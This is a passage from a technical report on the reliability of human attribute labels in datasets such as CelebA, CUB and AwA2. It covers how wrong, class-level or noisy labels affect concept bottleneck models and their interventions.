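The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and kappa is the fraction of that improvement the annotators achieved. In the example both $p_o$ and $p_e$ are 0.905, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. If the two annotators had each said yes to half of the images, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90.5% agreement would give a kappa of 0.81.

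Daneshjou and colleagues don't report kappa, but they publish how often each attribute occurs. Most are rare, with only 22 of the 48 appearing in at least 50 of the 3,230 images in the larger part of the dataset. Based on these frequencies, two people who ignored the pictures and said yes to each attribute at its usual rate would agree on about 92% of all answers in the larger part and 93% in the smaller part. The dermatologists' reported agreement was 92% and 94%.

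We can't judge how reliable the labels are from the 94% figure without knowing how it was calculated, and Daneshjou and colleagues don't say which answers they counted. If they left out the attributes that nobody marked as present, 94% would be very good, so we can't conclude that the dermatologists were guessing. Even if we knew the method, we could learn little from the figure about the rarest attributes. "Burrow" occurs five times in the larger part, so a random 300 of those images would probably contain one example or none.

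For a rare attribute, one or two changed answers can change kappa a lot, because it depends on a handful of images. Kappa also measures only agreement, so two annotators who share a misunderstanding can have a kappa of 1 and both be wrong.

### Audits of CelebA

Wu and colleagues tested the CelebA labels in three ways. First, they had two people independently label the same 1,000 random faces for all 40 attributes, to measure how consistently people can apply the attribute names. The two agreed on at least 95% of the faces for only 12 attributes.

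Wu and colleagues then checked how consistent CelebA's own labels are. Its images came from the web, so the same photograph often appears more than once with a different crop or brightness. They used face-recognition software to find likely copies, checked them by eye, and found 5,068 pairs. Both copies in a pair show the same face at the same moment, so they should have the same labels. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) had earlier compared different photographs of one person, which is a less strict test because a person can smile in one photograph and not in the next.

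For the third test, Wu and colleagues took the 12 attributes that people could label consistently and checked at least 500 "yes" labels and 500 "no" labels for each. Two people judged every face and discussed any disagreement until they agreed on an answer, which the researchers treated as correct.

The table gives results for 11 of the 40 attributes. For the duplicates, Wu and colleagues report an inconsistency score equal to 1 minus a kappa-type coefficient, so the fourth column gives 1 minus their score.

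| Attribute | Faces on which two annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicate pairs with conflicting CelebA labels (of 5,068) | Kappa for the duplicates | "Yes" labels that were wrong | "No" labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.98 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.995 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 0.92 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 16 | 79 | 0.87 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
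| No Beard | 34 | 119 | 0.92 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 17 | 178 | 0.93 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Wearing Necklace | 49 | 316 | 0.77 | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 0.92 | not checked | not checked |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.81 | not checked | not checked |
| Pointy Nose | 490 | 860 | 0.58 | not checked | not checked |
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.86 | not checked | not checked |

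The "Bald" attribute shows how misleading an overall accuracy figure can be. About 3% of the faces in the duplicate pairs are labelled bald. If that share holds for the whole collection, around 98% of all "Bald" labels, positive and negative, are correct, even though nearly half of the faces labelled bald are not bald. Someone training an attribute probe for baldness would take the positive examples from the faces labelled bald.

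The rarity of bald heads affects the first test as well. Wu and colleagues sort attributes by raw agreement, which puts "Bald" and "Mouth Slightly Open" next to each other, with 18 and 17 disagreements. About half of the faces have an open mouth, so annotators would agree by chance much less often on that attribute than on baldness. If the two annotators said yes at about the rates found in CelebA's labels, kappa would be about 0.97 for the open mouth and only about 0.7 for baldness.

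Some of the errors in the table depend on what counts as correct. Wu and colleagues judged cropped faces, so when a necklace lay outside the crop they counted a "yes" as wrong. If the company's annotators saw the full photograph, many of those labels were right for what they saw. Cropping can't explain the results for "Bald" or "No Beard", which concern the head itself. For beards and goatees, Wu and colleagues attributed part of the error to short facial hair, since it's unclear how much stubble makes a beard.

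Other checks of CelebA are smaller or less systematic. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) carefully reviewed 100 random images and found label errors in 15. It also found that "No Beard" was often missing where it should apply, which fits the 39.2% in the table. The 15% counts images with any noticeable mistake, so it can't be compared directly with the rates for single attributes. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports that CelebA's gender and age labels are often wrong. The larger audit doesn't support the claim about gender, since "Male" has some of the lowest error rates in the table. Wu and colleagues didn't measure the error rate for "Young", because their annotators disagreed about it on 169 of the 1,000 faces.

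### Graded answers for bird photographs

A yes-or-no label is 1 whether a wing is obviously brown or only probably brown. CUB's certainty ratings recover some of this difference, but Collins and colleagues found them hard to use. If a worker picks "dagger-shaped" for a beak and rates the answer "probably", we don't know whether that means 60% or 90%. We also don't know which other shapes the worker thought possible. They may be certain that the beak isn't round and only be unsure whether to call it dagger-shaped or pointed. Collins and colleagues tried several ways to turn the ratings into probabilities and fed the results to a trained model as interventions. The choice of conversion sometimes changed the model's accuracy greatly. Saralajew and colleagues also had to choose a conversion when they trained on individual workers' answers. They gave each answer a weight of 0.1, 0.4, 0.75 or 1,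 from "not observable" up to "definitely".

Collins and colleagues collected new labels, called CUB-S, in which people state their uncertainty directly. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and each person answered all 28 questions about two photographs. For each question, participants ticked every value that seemed plausible and used a slider to give each a number from 0 to 100. Someone looking at the beak could answer 70 for dagger-shaped and 30 for pointed, and leave round at 0. This produced 4,984 graded answers. Collins and colleagues chose about half of the photographs because their models had misclassified them, so the set is harder than usual.

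A graded answer is only useful if the numbers mean something. When a person gives 80 to many different attributes, about 80% of those attributes should be present, and a person whose numbers match in this way is well calibrated. To measure this, Collins and colleagues used the expected calibration error. One standard way to compute it is to sort a person's answers into bins of similar confidence and calculate

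$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, \big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall into bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average stated confidence. If someone gives 90 to 20 attributes and 15 of them are present, that bin has a gap of 0.15.

Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. Easy answers partly explain the good scores, since anyone can correctly leave "purple" at 0 for nearly every bird. The most common answers were 0 and 100. Attributes given low numbers were present more often than participants said, and those given high numbers were present less often. Participants also rarely used "buff", a yellowish brown, even for birds that were buff. Collins and colleagues judged answers against the original CUB labels averaged over each species, so a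 participant who correctly described an unusual bird would lose points. They say these averages are only an approximation of the correct answers.

Interventions are harder to evaluate when the person making them may be unsure. In most experiments, a program stands in for the person and inserts the correct 0 or 1. Collins and colleagues inserted probabilities instead. They tested ordinary concept bottleneck models and concept embedding models, a variant that represents each attribute by a list of numbers as well as a score. Even a little simulated uncertainty made interventions much less effective on UMNIST and CheXpert.

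The stop-sign model from the first part of this report shows how this can happen. It scored "stop sign" as red + 3 × octagonal + 3 × says STOP, and "no entry" as red + 5 × round. For the blurry photo, it predicted 0.95 for red and 0.30 for "says STOP". Suppose the person can't make out the shape either, and sets both octagonal and round to 0.5. The stop-sign score is then 0.95 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 3.35, and the no-entry score is 0.95 + 2.5 = 3.45, so the model's answer is still "no entry", by a margin of 0.10.

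If the model had instead predicted the shape correctly, with 0.9 for octagonal and 0.1 for round, it would have answered "stop sign", by 4.55 to 1.45. An "I can't tell" from the person would again replace both values with 0.5, giving the same final scores as before and changing a correct answer to a wrong one. The replacement discards the model's estimates even though the person had no better ones.

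Using the answers from CUB-S, Collins and colleagues found that some uncertain interventions corrected a wrong species prediction, while others turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Training a model on graded labels made it more robust, but in the simulations too much uncertainty in the training labels was harmful. On CUB-S, this kind of training recovered only some of the lost accuracy. Checking whether a person's answer is better than the system's own prediction before accepting it would also help, and Collins and colleagues suggest this as future work.

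Forcing the person to answer yes or no doesn't solve the problem, because the model can't distinguish a guess from something the person saw clearly. For the blurry sign, a correct guess gives the right class, but a wrong one makes "no entry" win by a wide margin.

### Careless mistakes, unclear pictures and disputed words

Annotators disagree for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another. The easiest to fix is carelessness, such as clicking the wrong box. If three workers label each image and each independently mislabels 10% of the images, the majority label is wrong on only 2.8% ($3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3$). Using a classifier to find suspicious labels is cheaper. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* trains a model on part of CelebA, predicts the labels of the rest, and ranks images by how badly their labels fit the predictions.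 Of the 100 most suspicious images, 67 had errors, compared with 15 of 100 randomly chosen images.

Neither method works well when annotators share a misunderstanding, because extra workers would repeat it and the classifier would learn it. The duplicates suggest that annotators shared a misunderstanding of "Bald". If the wrong "Bald" labels were random slips, the other copy of a wrongly labelled face would nearly always be labelled "not bald", and about 43% of the faces labelled bald would have a copy with the opposite label. The actual figure is 25 out of 306, or 8%, so the same face usually got the same wrong label twice. The company's annotators may have used "bald" more broadly than Wu and colleagues did, perhaps for thinning hair. Nobody outside the company knows how it assigned the labels, so it's also possible that one person labelled both copies or that the company copied labels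 between them.

"High Cheekbones" is an even clearer example. Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on about half of the faces, but CelebA's labels for the duplicates have a kappa of 0.86. Whoever assigned those labels seems to have had a fairly stable idea of high cheekbones that other people don't share. A model could learn that idea and score well on the CelebA labels, but its "high cheekbones" might mean little to the person reading the explanation.

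The usual remedy for disagreement about a word is a written definition that covers awkward cases. Even "Eyeglasses" needs one, because all three disagreements concerned glasses pushed up onto the head. For "Wearing Hat", most of the 14 disagreements were about scarves, visors and other headwear. Wu and colleagues wrote a detailed definition for "Mouth Slightly Open", which counts a mouth as open if there is a straw or cigarette between the lips, even if the lips touch everywhere else. Using this definition, they first corrected one part of the collection by hand, then trained classifiers on that part to find which other labels needed checking. In all, they corrected 60,858 images by hand, about 30% of the collection.

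A dataset designer could reduce disagreement over "red" and "rufous" by showing workers colour samples, hiring birdwatchers, or merging the two values, though merging loses the distinction. No definition will make people agree on "Attractive", so the designer can at most ask many people, report what share said yes, and say who was asked.

A clear definition doesn't help when the image lacks the necessary information. For example, a microphone may hide whether a mouth is open, and adding more annotators would only show how people guess. These cases need a third answer besides yes and no. Wu and colleagues added "information not visible" and used it for 797 images. They also removed 166 unusable images, including some without a visible face. Graded answers can record this kind of doubt too, but a score of 50 for "brown back" could mean that the back is hidden or that its colour is between brown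 and grey, and a separate "not visible" option distinguishes the two.

Researchers can often identify the cause of a disagreement by asking the annotators again. Someone who made a slip will usually correct it, whereas people who understand a word differently will each repeat their own answer. If the image is unclear, annotators who normally agree will disagree on it.

Even a careful person with written rules can be inconsistent when labelling a property that varies continuously. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) reports on camera images that people sorted by how much cloud hid the view. The rules distinguished "substantial cloud overlap" from "mostly or completely hidden", but crowd workers kept confusing the two. The main annotator relabelled 232 images after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels, though most of the changes were small. When the annotator gave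 an image a visibility class both times, 94% of the second answers were within one step of the first, and 89% stayed on the same side of a simple division into good and poor. Yes-or-no attributes like "Young" or "Big Nose" also divide a continuous range at some point.

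## Should a label describe the image or the class?

The crowd workers and dermatologists in the previous part labelled individual images. Labelling classes instead takes much less work, and researchers usually receive CUB and AwA2, the two most common datasets in research on concept bottleneck models, with class-level labels.

### A table of animals that predates the photographs

Psychologists collected the labels in Animals with Attributes, the first version of AwA2, long before anyone chose its pictures. *Default Probability* (Osherson, Stern and colleagues, 1991) used undergraduates' judgements about mammals to test a theory of how people judge probabilities from the similarity between things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), Osherson and his co-author Wilkie asked people to rate whether each of 48 animals had each of 85 features, such as whether an elephant is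 "gray".

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, collected photographs of the 50 animals in a version of this table. (A University of Washington note on the data credits the ratings "primarily" to Osherson and colleagues, so somebody else may have added the last two animals.) Each animal has a row of 85 numbers for how strongly people associate it with each attribute, and every photograph of the animal gets that row. A photograph of an elephant covered in red dust gets the same value for "gray" as a photograph of any other elephant. The dataset's page, ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), lists 30,475 photographs, so 4,250 ratings supply about 2.6 million labels.

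Class-level labels suited Lampert and colleagues, who wanted a model to recognise animals it had never seen in training. The model predicts the attributes of a new photograph and picks the animal whose row of attributes fits best, so the row serves as a definition of the class.

For the second version, ISTA (2017) gathered 37,322 new photographs and kept the old table of labels. On the recommended test, Lampert's method correctly identified 44% of the unseen animals with the old photographs and 46% with the new ones. ISTA could replace the photographs without changing any labels only because the labels held no information about individual photographs.

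### Majority voting on the bird photographs

CUB started with image-level labels, which Koh and colleagues converted in three steps:

1. For each species and attribute, they looked at the workers' answers across the photographs of that species and recorded a 1 if more than half were yes. CUB has about 59 photographs per species.
2. They gave the result to every photograph of the species, in place of the worker's own answer.
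3. They dropped any attribute that now had a 1 for fewer than 10 of the 200 species, which left 112 of the original 312.

They did this because individual workers' answers were noisy, and a vote this large removes nearly all random mistakes. If each worker independently gets an attribute wrong 20% of the time, a majority of 59 workers is wrong less than once in a million. When all birds of a species share an attribute and every photograph shows it, the vote gives an almost perfect label without collecting more annotations. Koh and colleagues thought CUB mostly met these two conditions, except where parts are hidden or where birds differ by sex or age.

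Later researchers adopted the procedure. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) repeats it and reports that it improves performance, but warns that it can harm fairness in some cases. The procedure could mislabel a minority within a class. Male red-winged blackbirds, for instance, are black and females are streaky brown, so if most of the photographs show males, the females get the males' labels.

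The vote is less helpful when workers use different words for the same thing, as with "red" and "rufous". Suppose 45% of workers call a species' belly red and 40% call it rufous. Neither answer passes 50%, so the species gets a 0 for both. The third step removes colours that few species have. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, part of a current software library, lists the 112 attributes that remain, and red and rufous aren't among them for any part of the bird. The 200 species include the cardinal, the scarlet tanager and the vermilion flycatcher, but a bottleneck model that uses this list can't include redness in its explanation for recognising any of them. The library also downloads Koh and colleagues' processed labels, so its users get the class-level labels by default.

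### How to predict attributes without seeing them

Once the labels are class-level, the attribute vector is a function of the species. Let $T$ be the table with one row per species and one column per attribute, and let $y(x)$ be the species in photograph $x$. The label for attribute $j$ is then

$$c_j(x) = T[y(x),\, j].$$

A model that recognises the species, whether from the head, the background or anything else, can get every attribute right from that species' row in the attribute table. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument about CUB, and it applies equally to the animal and traffic-sign labels.

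The model doesn't need to be perfect at recognising species either. Suppose it names the right species in a share $A$ of photographs, and that when it is wrong, the guessed and true species differ in $d$ of the $k$ attributes on average. Looking up the guessed species then gives

$$\text{attribute accuracy} = 1 - (1 - A)\,\frac{d}{k}.$$

With $A = 0.8$, $d = 20$ and $k = 112$, attribute accuracy is 96.4%. Koh and colleagues' joint model got 3.1% of attributes and 19.9% of species wrong. A lookup with the same species errors would match the model's attribute accuracy if the species it confused differed in about 17 attributes, and beat it if they differed in fewer. We therefore can't determine from attribute accuracy alone whether their model works by lookup.

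In an invented example, a species has 60 photographs, and workers label each one for "striped tail", one of the 112 attributes. They see a striped tail in 36 photographs. In nine they can see the tail but report no stripes, and in 15 something hides the tail, so they answer no. Because 36 of 60 is a majority, all 60 photographs get a 1.

Suppose one model uses the tail and its predictions match the workers' answers, so it predicts yes for 36 photographs and scores 60%. A second model recognises the species from its head and always predicts yes, so it scores 100%. The training loss is also lower for the second model, even on a photograph where a branch hides the tail.

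Interventions on such a photograph are also awkward. When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections, they set the attributes of hidden parts to 0, whatever the species' row contained. If a model had learned to predict a striped tail behind the branch, the intervention would change its answer to no, even though the training label was yes.

### Where bird models get their accuracy

Saralajew and colleagues examined whether the attributes can account for how well these models recognise birds. They first compared the two sets of labels on the 112 attributes. The 82–84% agreement reported earlier holds at every certainty threshold. Agreement is lowest for attributes that photographs often hide, such as details of the tail, and higher for overall colour and size.

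Most attributes are absent from most species, so a lot of the agreement is due to chance. An agreement of 82% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5 if a fifth of the class-level labels are yes, and about 0.2 if a tenth are.

In 64–65% of the conflicts, the worker reported an attribute whose class-level label is 0. The hidden tail is a conflict in the other direction, so cases like it make up at most about 36% of conflicts. Mix-ups between values can't explain the imbalance, because a worker who picks brown for a grey wing creates one conflict in each direction. A split vote can explain it, because if no belly colour wins a majority, every worker who named a colour conflicts with a class-level 0 and nobody conflicts the other way. Workers who report a feature that only a minority of the species has, or who tick too many values, also create conflicts with a class-level 0.

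The audit then measured how well the attributes alone identify a species by training three kinds of classifier on the workers' image-level answers, without the photographs. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Using only the "definitely" answers lowered accuracy to about 25%, because it discarded too much information. The audit didn't run this test on class-level labels, since a classifier could simply match each row of labels to its species.

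For comparison, they trained concept bottleneck models and concept embedding models on each set of labels. They also checked how well a linear classifier could identify the species from a trained model's attribute scores. The table shows each model's attribute accuracy, measured against the kind of label it was trained on.

| Model | Training labels | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy from the attribute scores alone |
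|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | class-level | 94.8% | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | image-level | 80.2% | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| Concept embedding | class-level | 94.9% | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Concept embedding | image-level | 79.8% | 67.5% | 52.2% |

A model that reproduced the workers' answers exactly would match only 82% of the class-level labels. To reach 95%, a model has to predict the attributes typical of the species even where the worker reported something else. High attribute accuracy on these labels is therefore a sign that the model infers attributes from the species, when a bottleneck is supposed to do the reverse.

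In the last column, the bottleneck models reach nearly their full species accuracy from the attribute scores alone. Most of the information therefore passes through the scores, but they carry more than the attribute names suggest. The concept embedding models lose 7 to 15 percentage points when limited to the scores, because their final prediction also uses the lists of numbers behind each score. The bottleneck model trained on image-level labels still identifies 58% of species, well above 37.5%, so image-level labels don't remove the problem.

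To find out how species information enters the scores, Saralajew and colleagues trained variants of one network on class-level labels, varying how much of the picture each score could depend on. They trained them only to predict attributes, then fitted a linear classifier to identify the species from the scores. The classifier was 72% accurate when each score could depend on the whole picture, which was 224 pixels wide. Accuracy fell to 43% with square patches 33 pixels wide, 32% with 17-pixel patches and 16% with 9-pixel patches. Most of the species information in the scores therefore seems to come from a wider view of the bird and its surroundings.

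Accuracy in predicting the attributes also fell as the patches got smaller, from 96% to 90%, 84% and 76%, since a tiny patch can't show a shape or a pattern. The whole-picture and patch networks differ in other ways too, so Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the drop as an exact measure of how much comes from context.

They tested three other design choices:

- Training the 33-pixel network on species and attributes together raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut attribute accuracy from 90% to 71%. The task loss pulled the scores away from the attributes.
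- Predicting all attributes from one shared set of features, rather than a separate set for each, lowered both accuracies.
- An ordinary attribute score depends on the overall size of the activations as well as how well they match the attribute. Removing the effect of size from a standard bottleneck model cut its species accuracy from 40% to 3%, while attribute accuracy fell by only about one point. The size of the activations must have carried a lot of information about the species.

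The comparison most relevant to the choice of label used the 33-pixel network. Each of its scores comes from a single patch, so the researchers could check whether that patch was near the right part of the bird. They trained the network once on each set of labels, without giving it the positions of body parts. They counted a patch as correct if its centre was within about 34 pixels of the part, and used only photographs where the part was visible and the network had correctly predicted the attribute.

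| Attributes of the | Correct patch, class-level training | Correct patch, image-level training |
|---|---|---|
| head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| body | 18% | 46% |
| wing | 21% | 39% |
| tail | 1% | 8% |
| leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the network mostly predicted body, wing and tail attributes from the head, which is a good guide to the species. When it correctly predicted an attribute such as "striped tail", it almost never used a patch near the tail, even though the tail was visible. Image-level labels reduced this greatly for bodies and wings but hardly at all for legs. Blurring the head also lowered the class-level network's scores much more than blurring other parts.

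The audit covers one dataset and doesn't test interventions directly, but its results predict a problem for them. If the "striped tail" score depends on the head, the final layer learns to use that score as evidence of the species. A person who looks at the tail and corrects the score is then changing information about the head.

### Image-level labels contain errors too

A defender of majority voting could argue that the workers' labels are a poor standard for judging a model. Some workers labelled bodies and tails that were outside the picture, and the 82% agreement doesn't show which label is wrong when a worker's label conflicts with the majority label. Cleaner image-level labels might also identify more than 37.5% of species. Saralajew and colleagues accept this and treat the figure as a rough reference point, because an image model may also use legitimate detail that a yes-or-no answer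 leaves out.

One of the audit's results supports the defence of class-level labels. Concept bottleneck and concept embedding models trained on image-level labels matched those labels only 80% of the time, but matched the class-level labels 84% of the time. We would expect this if the models averaged out the workers' random mistakes and ended up closer to the consensus, but also if they had learned to recognise species and predict each species' typical attributes. An appendix to the audit concludes that the two sets of labels are "substantially consistent", whereas the main text describes a structural mismatch.

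Errors in the image-level labels don't justify using class-level labels instead, though. The lookup argument would hold even if every entry in the species table were correct. And in the patch experiment, the network trained on the noisy image-level labels used the correct region of the image more often than the one trained on class-level labels, for every part except the head.

Noise is a good reason to collect more answers, but those answers could come from several people looking at the same photograph. A vote among them would remove random mistakes while keeping the difference between a male and a female, or between a visible tail and a hidden one. Having five people answer the 28 questions about every CUB photograph would produce about 1.65 million answers. Relabelling only 500 test photographs this way would take 70,000 answers, enough to check whether a model trained on class-level labels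 describes individual birds correctly.

*CUB-S*, the relabelled photographs with graded answers, is a small step in this direction. A few of its photographs have answers from several people, though most have answers from only one person. It also covers all 312 attributes, and participants often gave some probability to attributes that Koh and colleagues had dropped.

### Labels that are partly class-level

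A dataset with image-level labels can still take some of them from the class. For example, the study that supplied Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays had radiologists assess most clinical signs only in participants who had arthritis of at least grade 2 in either knee at any visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set the missing signs to zero. Of the ten signs in their model, only the two for joint-space narrowing had been assessed in all participants.

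For those participants, the zeros came from the diagnosis rather than the x-ray, on the reasonable assumption that a healthy knee lacks signs of arthritis. A model could predict these zeros correctly by recognising a healthy knee, without checking for each sign. The zeros also made most grade 0 knees indistinguishable from grade 1 knees by their signs, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades.

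For birds, an easy compromise is to use CUB's visibility ratings to keep the class-level label where the part is visible and mark the part "not visible" elsewhere. Training would then stop rewarding a model for predicting a striped tail behind a branch. This wouldn't correct the labels of females that look different from males. A model could also still predict a visible tail's stripes from the head, because among photographs that show the tail, the label would still depend only on the species.

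## What do wrong labels do to a model trained on them?

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels by corrupting a known share of a dataset's labels and training a model on the result. Park, Mun and colleagues did this with CUB and AwA2 in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). They flipped each yes/no attribute label in the training data with a fixed probability, independently of the others. In their main experiments, they trained the attribute predictor and the final layer independently.

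| Attribute labels flipped | CUB: attribute accuracy | CUB: species accuracy | CUB: alignment score | AwA2: attribute accuracy | AwA2: animal accuracy | AwA2: alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.5% | 74.3% | 84.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% | 76.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 82.3% | 75.0% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 58.4% | 75.3% | 41.9% | 68.5% |

The concept alignment score measures how well a model's internal representations match the true attributes. On CUB, flipping 20% of the attribute labels lowered attribute accuracy by about five points but species accuracy by 24 points. Flipping only 10% cut species accuracy to 57.7%. Corrupting the class labels as well did little further damage.

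The attribute accuracy of 85.4% in the last row is weaker than Park and colleagues' comparison with random guessing (50%) suggests, because most attributes are absent from most birds. If a fifth of the labels are yes, a model that always predicts no scores 80%.

### Why rare attributes suffer most

Every attribute's labels flip at the same rate, but the flips do the most harm to the labels of rare attributes. CUB has about 6,000 training photographs. The rarest attributes on Koh and colleagues' list belong to 10 of the 200 species, so about 5% of the photographs, or 300, are correctly labeled yes. If 20% of the labels flip, 240 of those correct yes labels remain, and 1,140 of the 5,700 photographs without the attribute get a false yes. In total, 1,380 photographs, or 23%, are then labeled yes, and only 17% of those labels are correct.

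In general, if an attribute is present in a share $p$ of images and labels flip with probability $\gamma$, then

$$\text{share of yes labels that are true} = \frac{p(1-\gamma)}{p(1-\gamma) + (1-p)\gamma}.$$

For an attribute present in half of the images, flipping 20% of the labels would leave 80% of the yes labels correct. For the rare attribute, flipping 40% of the labels reduces the share of yes labels that are correct to 7%.

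The measured damage was just as uneven. Park and colleagues call an attribute susceptible if the model's accuracy on it falls by more than the average, and about 23% of the attributes were susceptible. After 40% of the labels were flipped, the model was right 39.6% of the time on susceptible attributes and 98.6% of the time on the others, so the susceptible attributes accounted for over 90% of the attribute errors. Similar attributes were susceptible when the experiment was repeated with different random flips.

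Park and colleagues suggest that the susceptible attributes are more ambiguous, and also point out that noise makes rare attributes harder to learn. Rarity seems to fit the figures better. An accuracy of 39.6% on a yes-or-no question is worse than guessing, which would happen if the model usually predicted no, the more common answer, for attributes that the bird does have.

Labels still carry information after random flips. In CUB, all photographs of a species have the same labels before any are flipped, and each species has about 30 training photographs. If 20% of the labels are flipped, a majority vote among the 30 copies of a label would be wrong about once in 7,000 times. An ideal learner could therefore recover almost the whole table of which species have which attributes. If 40% are flipped, about 14% of the table's entries would be wrong.

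AwA2 has about 750 photographs per animal, so a majority vote across each animal's photographs would almost always give the right label even with 40% of the labels flipped. But the model's accuracy fell to 41.9%. The networks evidently don't average out the errors as well as a vote would, perhaps because they learn to reproduce individual wrong labels. If so, better training methods could recover some of the lost accuracy.

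### How a few wrong attributes produce the wrong species

With 112 attributes, an accuracy of 91.6% means about nine wrong attributes per photograph. The model trained on clean labels gets about four wrong, and the one trained with 40% of labels flipped gets about 16. If errors were independent, even the model trained on clean labels would get all 112 right in only about 2% of photographs.

A classifier can still pick the right class despite some attribute errors if the classes' attribute vectors are far enough apart. Suppose two species differ in ten attributes, and a model picks the species whose vector is closer to its predictions. It chooses wrongly if it gets more than five of those ten wrong. If the errors after 40% flips were spread evenly, each attribute would be wrong 14.6% of the time, and the model would confuse the two species in about 0.1% of photographs. If all ten were susceptible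 attributes, each wrong 60.4% of the time, the figure would be about 64%.

The actual models seem closer to the second case. For 189 of the 200 species, the five attributes that most influenced the prediction were all in the susceptible set. This is plausible because a rare attribute rules out more species than a common one, which makes it more useful for prediction.

When a model chooses a class using a weighted sum of attributes, one wrong attribute with a large weight can outweigh several correct ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares this method with one that picks the class whose typical attribute vector is nearest to the predicted vector. Corrupting up to half of the predicted attributes at test time lowered the accuracy of both methods, but the nearest-vector method was consistently more accurate.

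### What correcting the attributes can't repair

Park and colleagues simulated a person who corrects every predicted attribute. This bypasses the attribute predictor, so the result depends only on the final layer. The corrections would fix the problem if it were only in the predicted attributes.

| Attribute labels flipped in training | Species accuracy with every attribute corrected |
|---|---|
| none | 99.8% |
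| 10% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 53.1% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the final layer still works well, so most of the lost accuracy must come from the attribute predictions it receives. With 40% flipped, the layer misidentifies nearly half of the birds even when given perfect attributes, and does worse than the clean model without any corrections. In independent training, the layer also learns from the flipped labels, which distorts its weights. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" was one of the most influential attributes in the clean model but had very little weight after 40% of the labels were flipped.

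If the rule that connects attributes to classes is known, as it is for traffic signs, a designer can write the final layer by hand. Skirzyński and colleagues tried this on pictures of puzzle boards, classified as valid or invalid. When 30% of the class labels in the training set were flipped, the model with the handwritten rule lost no accuracy, a bottleneck model that had to learn the rule lost about five points, and an ordinary network lost about 20. A handwritten rule would also protect the final layer from wrong attribute labels, but not the attribute predictor, which would still have to learn from them.

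In joint training, the class labels also shape the attribute predictions. With 40% of the attribute labels flipped, the joint model's species accuracy was still 50.1%, compared with 4.0% for the independent model. But its attribute accuracy was only 57.3%, well below the roughly 80% a model could get by always answering no. Because the class labels were still correct, the joint model could learn to encode the species in its attribute scores, regardless of what the attributes were named. Someone who checked only species accuracy would prefer this model, even though its explanations are close to worthless.

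### Remedies and their measured gains

Park and colleagues tested a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ that make the loss $L$ small. The sharpness-aware method looks for weights whose loss stays small when they change slightly:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} L(w + \varepsilon).$$

At each step, the method moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. In a simplified two-layer model, Park and colleagues show that the method acts like a penalty on large activations and weights, which limits how much a wrong label can affect training.

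On CUB, this raised species accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% without flips, from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% flips, and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flips. The largest gain came with clean labels, so on CUB the method seems to improve training in general rather than protect specifically against wrong labels. On AwA2, the gains increased with the share of flips, from 1.3 to 3.4 to 4.7 points.

Choosing carefully which attributes to correct helped more. Correcting the susceptible attributes is most useful, but identifying them requires comparison with a model trained on clean labels. Park and colleagues instead chose attributes by the model's own uncertainty. If $\hat{c}$ is the predicted probability that an attribute is present, the model's uncertainty about it is the entropy $-\hat{c}\log\hat{c} - (1-\hat{c})\log(1-\hat{c})$, which is highest when $\hat{c} = 0.5$. The table shows species accuracy on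 CUB after correcting either randomly chosen attributes or the most uncertain ones.

| Labels flipped | No corrections | 5 random | 5 most uncertain | 10 most uncertain | 10 most uncertain, with sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.3% | 75.6% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 56.2% | 71.2% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

With 20% of labels flipped, ten well-chosen corrections make the model more accurate than the clean model is without corrections, but with 40% flipped, even the two remedies together help very little. The simulated person who makes the corrections is always right, and wrong corrections harmed models trained on flipped labels more than they harmed the clean model.

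*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss function instead. It adapts a method for training language models on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. For each attribute, the model draws a yes or no at random according to its current probabilities. Training updates the model only when the drawn answer differs from the label, in which case it treats the label as the preferred answer and makes the usual cross-entropy update. The method assumes only that the label is better than the model's guess, not that it is correct.

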